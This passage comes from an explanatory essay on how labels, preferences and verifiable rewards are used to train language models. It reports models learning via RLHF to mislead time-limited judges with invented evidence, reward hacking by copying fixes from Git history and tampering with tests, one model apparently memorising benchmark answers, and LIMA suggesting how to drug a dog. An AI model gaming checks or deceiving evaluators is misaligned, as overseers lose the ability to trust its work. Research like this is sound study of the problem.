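The conversations also did not improve scores on tests of coding and general knowledge, while increasing the size of the base model raised them steadily. The best imitation model answered a question about two reinforcement learning methods with a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, but nearly every claim was wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

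The drop from 17% to 10% may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and models trained on chatty conversations may have stopped giving short answers. The gain in the last row may come partly from models learning to give short answers, because 6,000 questions are too few to have taught them most of the answers on the test.

Gudibande and colleagues agree with LIMA that knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, but their conclusion is less optimistic. To match a stronger model across all kinds of tasks, a developer would need either a better base model or a set of demonstrations closer in size to a pre-training collection. They also warn that demonstrations can do harm if they contain facts the base model hasn't learned, because the model can't connect the answers with anything it has learned and is trained to guess confidently.

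### Five rounds of preferences

The Llama 2 researchers checked 180 human-written demonstrations by hand against the outputs of the model trained on them, and found that the model's outputs were often just as good. They then moved from collecting demonstrations to collecting comparisons. Imitation can't make a model much better than the people it imitates, but people can still say which of two good responses they prefer.

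Annotators wrote a prompt, got two responses from different versions of the model, and picked one. Meta had them compare only two responses, rather than rank many as InstructGPT's annotators did, so that the same amount of work would cover more prompts. New comparisons arrived every week, and Meta used them to train better reward models and five successive chat models. In each round, the language model generated many responses to each prompt, the latest reward model selected the best one, and Meta trained the language model on the selected responses.

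| Version | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | New comparisons and reward models | Steady improvement |
| V3 | Trained only on responses from V2 | Ahead of ChatGPT according to Meta's reward models, but worse at writing rhymes |
| V4 | Added the best responses from all earlier versions | Recovered the lost abilities |
| V5 | Added reinforcement learning | Preferred to ChatGPT over 60% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge |

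Human raters judged the models less favorably than GPT-4 did. In Meta's human evaluation, the largest model was about level with ChatGPT, winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning.

It's hard to say how much of the progress came from the extra comparisons, because the prompts and training methods also changed. The reward models kept getting more accurate as the data grew and showed no sign of levelling off. Still, the final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on only 63% of helpfulness pairs, and on 81% of those where annotators considered one response significantly better.

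Meta needed new comparisons for each round because, as with InstructGPT, a reward model becomes less reliable when the chat model's responses become less like the ones annotators judged.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

If developers keep training a language model against the same reward model, the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses first get better and then get worse. This is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, using the gold model's score as the true reward.

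They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of log(p_new / p_old), the same quantity that InstructGPT's training penalised. Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. At d = 2, the KL divergence is 4, so a typical response is about 55 times (e⁴) as likely under the new model as under the old one.

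With reinforcement learning, the true reward R followed this curve, where α and β are constants fitted to the results:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

A developer can also leave the language model as it is, have it write n responses, and use the one that the reward model scores highest. In that case KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the curve is

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

Gao and colleagues chose the second formula based on results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

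Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for picking the best of n. The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for α = 0.3 and two values of β. These numbers are invented to show the shape.

| Distance d | True reward, β = 0.10 | True reward, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 7.4 | 0.74 (peak) | 1.03 |
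| 12 | 0.62 | 1.21 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 1.25 (about the peak) |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

With β = 0.10, a model trained to d = 20 is no better than it was at the start. Lowering β by a fifth makes almost no difference near the start, but it raises the peak by about 70% and more than doubles the distance at which the peak occurs. A rough reward model may therefore be good enough for a little training but not for a lot.

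More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β didn't change regularly enough with the amount of data to fit a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help at all, although repeating pre-training text does help. Using 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot.

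The decline happens partly because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will then write longer and longer answers. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of β. The scores also contain simple noise, which on its own would only slow the improvement.

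In one example, the small reward model scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top-scoring answer among 10 responses was a sponge, which is correct. Among 100 it was a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the gold model also scores some answers oddly. The experiment leaves out errors caused by the difference between what annotators choose and what people really want.

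Collecting new comparisons partway through, as Meta did, should help. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds and the constants stay the same, the formula becomes

R(d) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

With β = 0.10, training to d = 12 in one round gives 0.62, while two rounds of d = 6 give 1.45. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit of repeated rounds but didn't test it, and it can't hold for very large k. Llama 2 offers weak support. Meta checked its models with a second reward model trained on other data, found no sign of overoptimisation, and guessed that the repeated rounds were helping.

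A penalty on KL divergence was less useful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The model stayed closer to its starting point but didn't get a higher true reward at any given distance from it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these models overoptimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits them well when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The evidence that the curve rises and falls is therefore fairly general, but both studies used a model as the final judge.

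### What the number depends on

LIMA needed few labels partly because its base model could already write good answers. A given set of demonstrations helps much less when a model hasn't learned the relevant ability in pre-training. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on Tülu 3's almost one million demonstrations, 15% of them about coding, and tested them on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 35% to 59%, while SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from solving one problem to solving three.

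LIMA's training examples also covered a narrow range of situations. Only 13 of them fully or partly refused a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began explaining how to give it. Zhou and colleagues also say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product to unlucky sampling and hostile prompts.

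Some of these gaps take very few labels to fill. LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when tested in longer conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. The pre-training data presumably included plenty of dialogue, so fine-tuning only had to get the model to produce it.

But a general assistant has a great many such gaps. If, for illustration, there were 10,000 kinds of situation and each took 30 examples, a developer would need 300,000 examples, even though each lesson was easy. Choosing examples by quality alone can leave some kinds out. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the highest-rated examples in an early version of their set, the Llama model fell behind on programming. They fixed this by also choosing for a range of tasks.

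Generalisation, which InstructGPT also showed, reduces the number of labels needed. LIMA failed on 4 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set (20%), compared with 6 of 50 mostly familiar ones (12%). That is encouraging for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, but the samples are tiny, and a company with millions of users would still have to find the failures and collect labels for them.

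## Why do good labels get harder to obtain as models improve?

LIMA's failures in longer conversations were easy to fix partly because anybody could see them. A better model makes subtler mistakes, which take more skill and time to notice, and fewer people can write tasks that bring them out. Labels get harder to obtain for several reasons, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

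### How often judges agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group only for testing, without screening them, and that group agreed 77% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have produced more agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, whom the company had chosen mainly for how well they conversed with the model.

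Experts don't clearly do better. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of real tasks from many occupations, experts in each occupation compared finished work and agreed 71% of the time, even though each comparison took over an hour on average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each judged by three experts. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

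These rates come from different tasks, so they can't show whether agreement falls as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a more useful comparison within one project. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a model trained only by imitation, but about 65% of the time when both came from the same model after reinforcement learning. Developers who keep improving a model mostly need comparisons of the second kind. Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs that the researchers discussed. In many of these cases, one researcher had probably missed something, though people also tend to give way in a discussion.

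*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Physicians had judged whether chatbot responses met written criteria, and they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Part of this pattern results from measuring a response's quality by how many physicians passed it, but a weaker version remained after the researchers corrected for that.

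Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fixing these flaws in the cases would therefore help only a little, because they explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

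### What more judges can fix

If two judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, each judge is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three judges is right when all three or exactly two are right, so its accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%, where p is the accuracy of one judge. The table also includes the easiest and hardest comparisons from the summarisation project.

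| Agreement between two judges | One judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 92% |

Five judges on the hardest comparisons are slightly less accurate than three judges on comparisons with 73% agreement. A developer therefore has to pay more judges per comparison to keep label quality constant as the comparisons get harder.

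The formula fits the little evidence there is. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with each other and with the researchers 72% of the time. If everyone was equally accurate, the majority vote of three labellers should have agreed with a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%.

But this check can't detect errors that labellers and researchers share. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, the worse response contains a plausible falsehood that fools every judge, so they all agree on the wrong answer. If overall agreement is still 73%, each judge is right only about 73% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 82% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 90%. This kind of shared error probably caused InstructGPT's excessive hedging.

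The formula also assumes that each comparison has a right answer. Two people who prefer different poems haven't necessarily made a mistake, and a majority vote would only remove the minority's taste from the data.

### Approval without correctness

A model trained to win people's approval can get better at writing wrong answers that people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to make the model deceptive.

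The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program worked. The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning.

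For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

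The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 problems per task. The readers had three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
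| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. After the models were trained with the first reward model, the readers made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

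The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. In one example, its program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

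The time limits matter a lot. Five thousand tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Groups of people without a time limit had established the correct answers. The experiment shows what can happen when judges have less time than the task needs, but it doesn't measure how often patient experts would be fooled. Still, much of the feedback that developers use is hasty. Wen and colleagues note that it often comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each judgement.

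Developers can have other models help judges. These models could, for example, point out errors, write tests, break the task into parts or argue for the opposite answer. Wen and colleagues cite several such methods but say few of the studies tested them on errors that look convincing. They also tried a detector that examines a network's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in their experiment.

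### Writing tasks that a model can't do

A reinforcement learning task has to be hard enough that the current model sometimes fails, because a model learns almost nothing from a task it always solves. Somebody also has to know the right answer. As models improve, some old tasks become useless and fewer people can write new ones.

circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes how this affected a friend, R, who was studying mathematics and philosophy at a British university. He worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies.

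R submitted maths questions that each had a single final answer, and a model tried to reconstruct the reasoning from that answer. He marked the first wrong line, corrected it and let the model continue, usually three or four times before the argument was complete. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer. If the model solved a question quickly, Outlier considered it too easy and didn't pay him, so he could spend an hour writing questions and earn nothing, although he enjoyed looking for ones that would beat the model.

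Programming tasks can quickly become too easy for models. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Someone writing tasks of that difficulty, and keeping only those the model failed, would have had to write about 1.3 tasks for each usable one at the beginning and 5 at the end. Writing harder tasks would help, but fewer people can do it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which typically take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours and, for the hardest ones, days.

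The pool of task writers is plausibly shrinking, but R's experience is one case and doesn't show how many people can still do the work. The pool also shrinks more for some tasks than for others. Someone with no special education can still show a robot how to put away a cup, even if very few people can write a useful algebra problem for the best language models.

Even experts who know the answer may leave out steps that seem obvious to them when they write demonstrations. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared explanations of fiction writing that an expert wrote alone with ones drawn out of the same expert in conversation. Three language models rated the reasoning in the conversations as much more natural. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 20 explanations and the conversations were between the two researchers themselves. The explanations written alone also contained more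 information for their length.

### Errors in expert-made tests

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails also tends to keep tasks with wrong reference answers, because the model appears to fail those too. Suppose 5% of submitted tasks have wrong reference answers and the model is marked as failing all of them. If the model solves 20% of the sound tasks, about 6% of the tasks it fails are flawed. If it solves 95% of the sound tasks, more than half are. Even if task writers make errors at a constant rate, the data gets worse as the model improves, unless reviewers catch the errors.

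Developers rarely publish audits of their training sets, so the best available evidence comes from tests. These are the main results:

| Test | What the auditors examined | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with close review of the 286 that an automatic filter flagged | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |
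| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | A subset of the exam's questions in these subjects | About 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer | 16% |

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a problem in open-source software, and tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests reject correct fixes. In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

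The 59.4% figure probably overstates the error rate for the whole test, because OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate would be about 16%. Even that is surprisingly high, because three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw. If each reviewer had caught 84% of the flaws, and their misses were unrelated, all three would have missed only about one flaw in 240. At least 82 flawed problems got through a review of 1,699, so the reviewers either caught a much smaller share or tended to miss the same flaws.

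SWE-Bench Pro was intended as an improvement, and OpenAI recommended it for several months before withdrawing the recommendation. A filter flagged suspect tasks, software agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions. OpenAI counted 200 of the 731 tasks as broken by this process, while human engineers, five per task, counted 249. Both figures could be too low, because nobody closely reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't flag.

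*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI also counts tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Without the tasks that mainly had this flaw, OpenAI's estimates fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Harder problems weren't more likely to be wrong on this test. The update affected 38% of the research-level problems (19 of 50) and 43% of the easier ones (128 of 300).

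The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) puts expert disagreement at 15.4%, based on samples of 200 questions. The rate was about 18% for the subset in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physical reasoning, found 16 physics questions whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

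In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some revisions fixed the explanation or formatting, so these counts don't mean that most of the answers were wrong. The unsettled questions include some on which experts disagreed and others that needed knowledge the team didn't have. Finding someone qualified to check an answer can therefore be as hard as finding someone to write the question.

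Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Some of this gain might come from the correction process, since the team used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs.

Errors like these would do more harm in training than in a test. If a developer used the `get_annotation` problem for reinforcement learning, the model would get no reward for most correct fixes and would be rewarded for guessing or remembering a name. A model could plausibly remember it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and that its written reasoning for one of them included details from the software's release notes.

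Better models can also make errors easier to find. OpenAI says its agents can inspect code, tests and failed attempts at a once impractical scale. The human engineers largely confirmed what the system flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. The engineers still found more flaws than the agents did, so the agents reduced expert work but didn't replace it.

### Labellers who use chatbots

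Labellers can also ask a chatbot to do the work, and those paid a fixed amount per label have a reason to. The temptation grows as chatbots improve. A preference label is a single choice, so it doesn't show how the labeller made it.

If many labellers use the same chatbot, they'll make the same mistakes. The developer might see agreement between labellers rise and conclude that the labels have improved, even though the labellers are no longer giving independent opinions. The developer would also be paying people for AI feedback it could have got directly from the chatbot.

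Outlier's rule against easy questions gave it some protection, because R couldn't earn anything from a question the model solved quickly, though he could still have used a stronger model from another company. Preference comparisons lack even this protection.

Using a model openly can also bias people if they read its opinion before forming their own. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had the engineers examine the problem, tests and reference solution and reach a judgement before seeing the automated analysis.

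### When judging is easier than producing

The supply of labels may be less worrying because judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. A person can recognise a good song without being able to write one. Meta relied on this when it moved from demonstrations to comparisons for Llama 2.

The reply is most convincing when the judge has something specific to check. *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a calculated value falls within a given range or whether a document includes a required field. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of these judgements.

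Deciding whether a whole answer is correct takes more interpretation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on whether answers were correct. Chance agreement makes that figure somewhat too favorable. For one of the weaker models, 13.6% of answers were correct, so two physicians who each randomly marked that share as correct would have agreed about 76% of the time.

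Developers can make broad judgements easier by splitting them into narrower ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. But the developer then has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, a decision the crowdworkers made themselves when they gave an overall preference.

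Written criteria don't always help as much as they did in *MKA*. HealthBench also used them, but its physicians still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Three language models classified about 70% of its criteria as calling for a value judgement, and physicians disagreed slightly more often about criteria with more wording that called for one.

Specific criteria also move some of the difficulty to the person who writes them. Someone has to calculate the correct figure before anyone can check that the one in a financial report is within 1% of it. FrontierMath is an extreme case because a program can compare a model's answer with the reference answer almost instantly, but confirming the reference answer can take a mathematician as long as solving the problem.

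## Do automatically checked tasks remove the need for human labels?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming, relies on automatic checks like the ones FrontierMath uses. RLVR needs no demonstrations or preference comparisons, so it's the most serious challenge to the claim that labels are scarce.

### Eight attempts at one problem

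Suppose the task is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because the software running it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program reads the final number in each solution and gives 1 for 24 and 0 for anything else. It then works out each attempt's advantage, which compares its score r with those of the group:

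A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. In its simplest form, the update is

change in parameters = η × average of [A × ∇ log p(attempt)]

Here ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction that raises the attempt's probability fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes the two correct solutions more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Real training programs also limit how much one update can change the probabilities.

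| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and nothing changes. A task the model always solves is therefore as useless as one it never solves, although both take computing time. The model has to succeed occasionally without help before there is anything to strengthen, which is why RLVR depends so heavily on pre-training. (The Minecraft agent without pre-training failed for the same reason.)

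Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a page-long digression, training reinforces the digression too. Training favors useful steps over useless ones only because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, and it takes many attempts for that difference to show.

### One bit at most

A pass/fail score contains very little information. The average amount, in bits, depends on the pass rate p:

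H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score contains, on average, 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.81 bits when it passes one time in four, 0.47 at one in ten, and 0.12 at one in 64. If the model always fails or always passes, the score contains no information because the result was certain in advance.

A written demonstration contains far more information than a pass/fail score. If a worked solution has 500 tokens and the model gave each a probability of one half, the solution contains 500 bits. A developer would need 500 scores to get that much at a pass rate of one half, where each score is most informative, or about 4,300 at a pass rate of one in 64. This comparison overstates the demonstration's advantage, because most of its bits concern wording, while all the information in a score is about whether the answer was right.

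The larger difference is that a person has to write the 500 tokens of the demonstration, while in RLVR the model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. RLVR therefore often uses human work efficiently, even though it uses computers inefficiently.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the method its best-known public test in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning without first showing it any demonstrations, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The update, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), was the one above with some safeguards. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model should score,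 while GRPO uses the average score of the attempts at the same question.

Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. The solutions grew much longer, and the model began checking its own steps and trying other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

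DeepSeek concludes that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. This fairly describes the training run, but the run relied on a lot of earlier human work. DeepSeek's mathematics data consisted of 26,000 exam and competition questions, whose answers people had worked out for students. For some programming problems, a model wrote candidate tests, and the researchers kept the tests that accepted correct programs from past contestants and rejected incorrect ones. They left out mathematical proofs because these were too difficult to check.

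The base model was also pre-trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. So the run shows that a model can learn to reason without anyone writing new examples of reasoning, but not that it can do so without any examples.

R1-Zero made a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek produced the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding thousands of conversational reasoning examples that people had helped to edit and check, about 800,000 further fine-tuning examples, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

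| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The extra training greatly improved the chat score but hardly changed the mathematics score. Some of the chat gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that language models rate highly, rather than better answers, because AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on another language model's preferences. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

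### Microsoft's three training runs

MAI-Thinking-1 provides cleaner evidence on learning to reason, because Microsoft AI tried to keep model-written text out of pre-training and started reinforcement learning from a model that had not seen reasoning traces, the written-out thinking of reasoning models. The company trained three specialist models separately, using a modified GRPO.

| Specialist | Training tasks | Source of the reward |
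|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | More than 5 million problems with answers, plus 160,000 competitive programming problems | A program or a model compares the answer with the reference; tests check code |
| Software and tool use | Software repairs from a pool of 265,617 verified tasks, plus 130,000 synthetic tool-use tasks | Tests, the final state of a database, and model judges |
| Helpfulness and safety | Instructions from experts and models, harmful and borderline requests, and real users' prompts | A reward model trained on human preferences, model judges, and programs for simple constraints |

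Most of the science problems came from sources such as textbooks, academic PDFs and competition archives. Language models extracted the questions, matched them with answers that were sometimes printed hundreds of pages away, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that guessing wouldn't earn a reward. Microsoft also tried to remove problems with faulty answers. When its strongest solver rarely agreed with the reference answer, a model judge compared that answer with the solver's most common one, both unlabeled. If the judge picked the solver's answer, Microsoft dropped the problem. This catches some errors, but if the judge shares the solver's mistakes, good problems get dropped too.

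To avoid wasting computing time, Microsoft had the model try each problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 12 times. The model then made up to 128 attempts at each remaining problem, and training used only those with a pass rate of 10% to 80%.

The run produced demonstrations as a by-product. Microsoft repeatedly collected the model's successful solutions and fine-tuned a fresh copy on around a million of them, so training could recover from crashes and move to newer base models without starting again. Microsoft combined the three specialists by fine-tuning one model on solutions from all of them. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

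Microsoft used human preferences to train the third specialist. It trained the reward model only on preferences from human annotators, who worked for several outside suppliers. Programs could check whether a response followed an instruction such as "use fewer than 10 words", but not whether an explanation was clear or an answer to an upset user was kind. Human preferences were not enough to ensure safety. In an audit of a set of responses, the reward model had given at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of those that broke Microsoft's safety policy. The company therefore gave the lowest reward to any response that a safety judge rejected, however well written it was.

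### Inside an RL environment

Textbook problems need little more than a question and an answer. A model learning to book travel or fix software also needs an RL environment to practise in, which supplies the actions the model can take and the software that responds to them. Each task adds an instruction and a grader.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. One environment they describe is a copy of the Airbnb website. The model clicks and types through the site to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of such tasks. Software-repair environments often have only one task each, because setting up another project takes fairly little work.

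Several interviewees wanted the current model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. With a 2% pass rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, while a group of 128 has a 92% chance. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because the model may start solving them later. But a task with a 0% pass rate may also be impossible, and one founder would trust such a task only after another person had solved it without seeing the answer.

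Another suggestion was to discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, so successful training keeps using up its tasks.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Suppose a model has to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong day in leap years. The person who built the task took a real project, went back to the version before the bug was fixed, and hid the tests, but accidentally left the later versions in Git, the tool that records the project's history. The model can pass every test by finding the original programmer's fix in that history and copying it.

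Suppose that two of eight attempts copy the repair while the other six work on the bug and fail. Each copy gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58, even one that was a single line short of working. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to cheat by searching the history next time, even though the grader worked as designed.

Microsoft AI found its own model doing this, as well as searching for solutions online and tampering with tests. The company deleted everything in the project history after the starting version, restricted internet access and restored the test files before grading. Other exploits were still possible, such as altering the testing software itself, so Microsoft had a language model monitor the attempts and people review the ones it flagged.

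The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use test on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. We'd expect this gap if training against a checker encourages models to search for loopholes, but the evidence is one pair of models under one test's rules. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though newer models hack rewards less than those of a year earlier. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

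### Rubrics for work without a clean check

No program can decide whether a legal memo is persuasive. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

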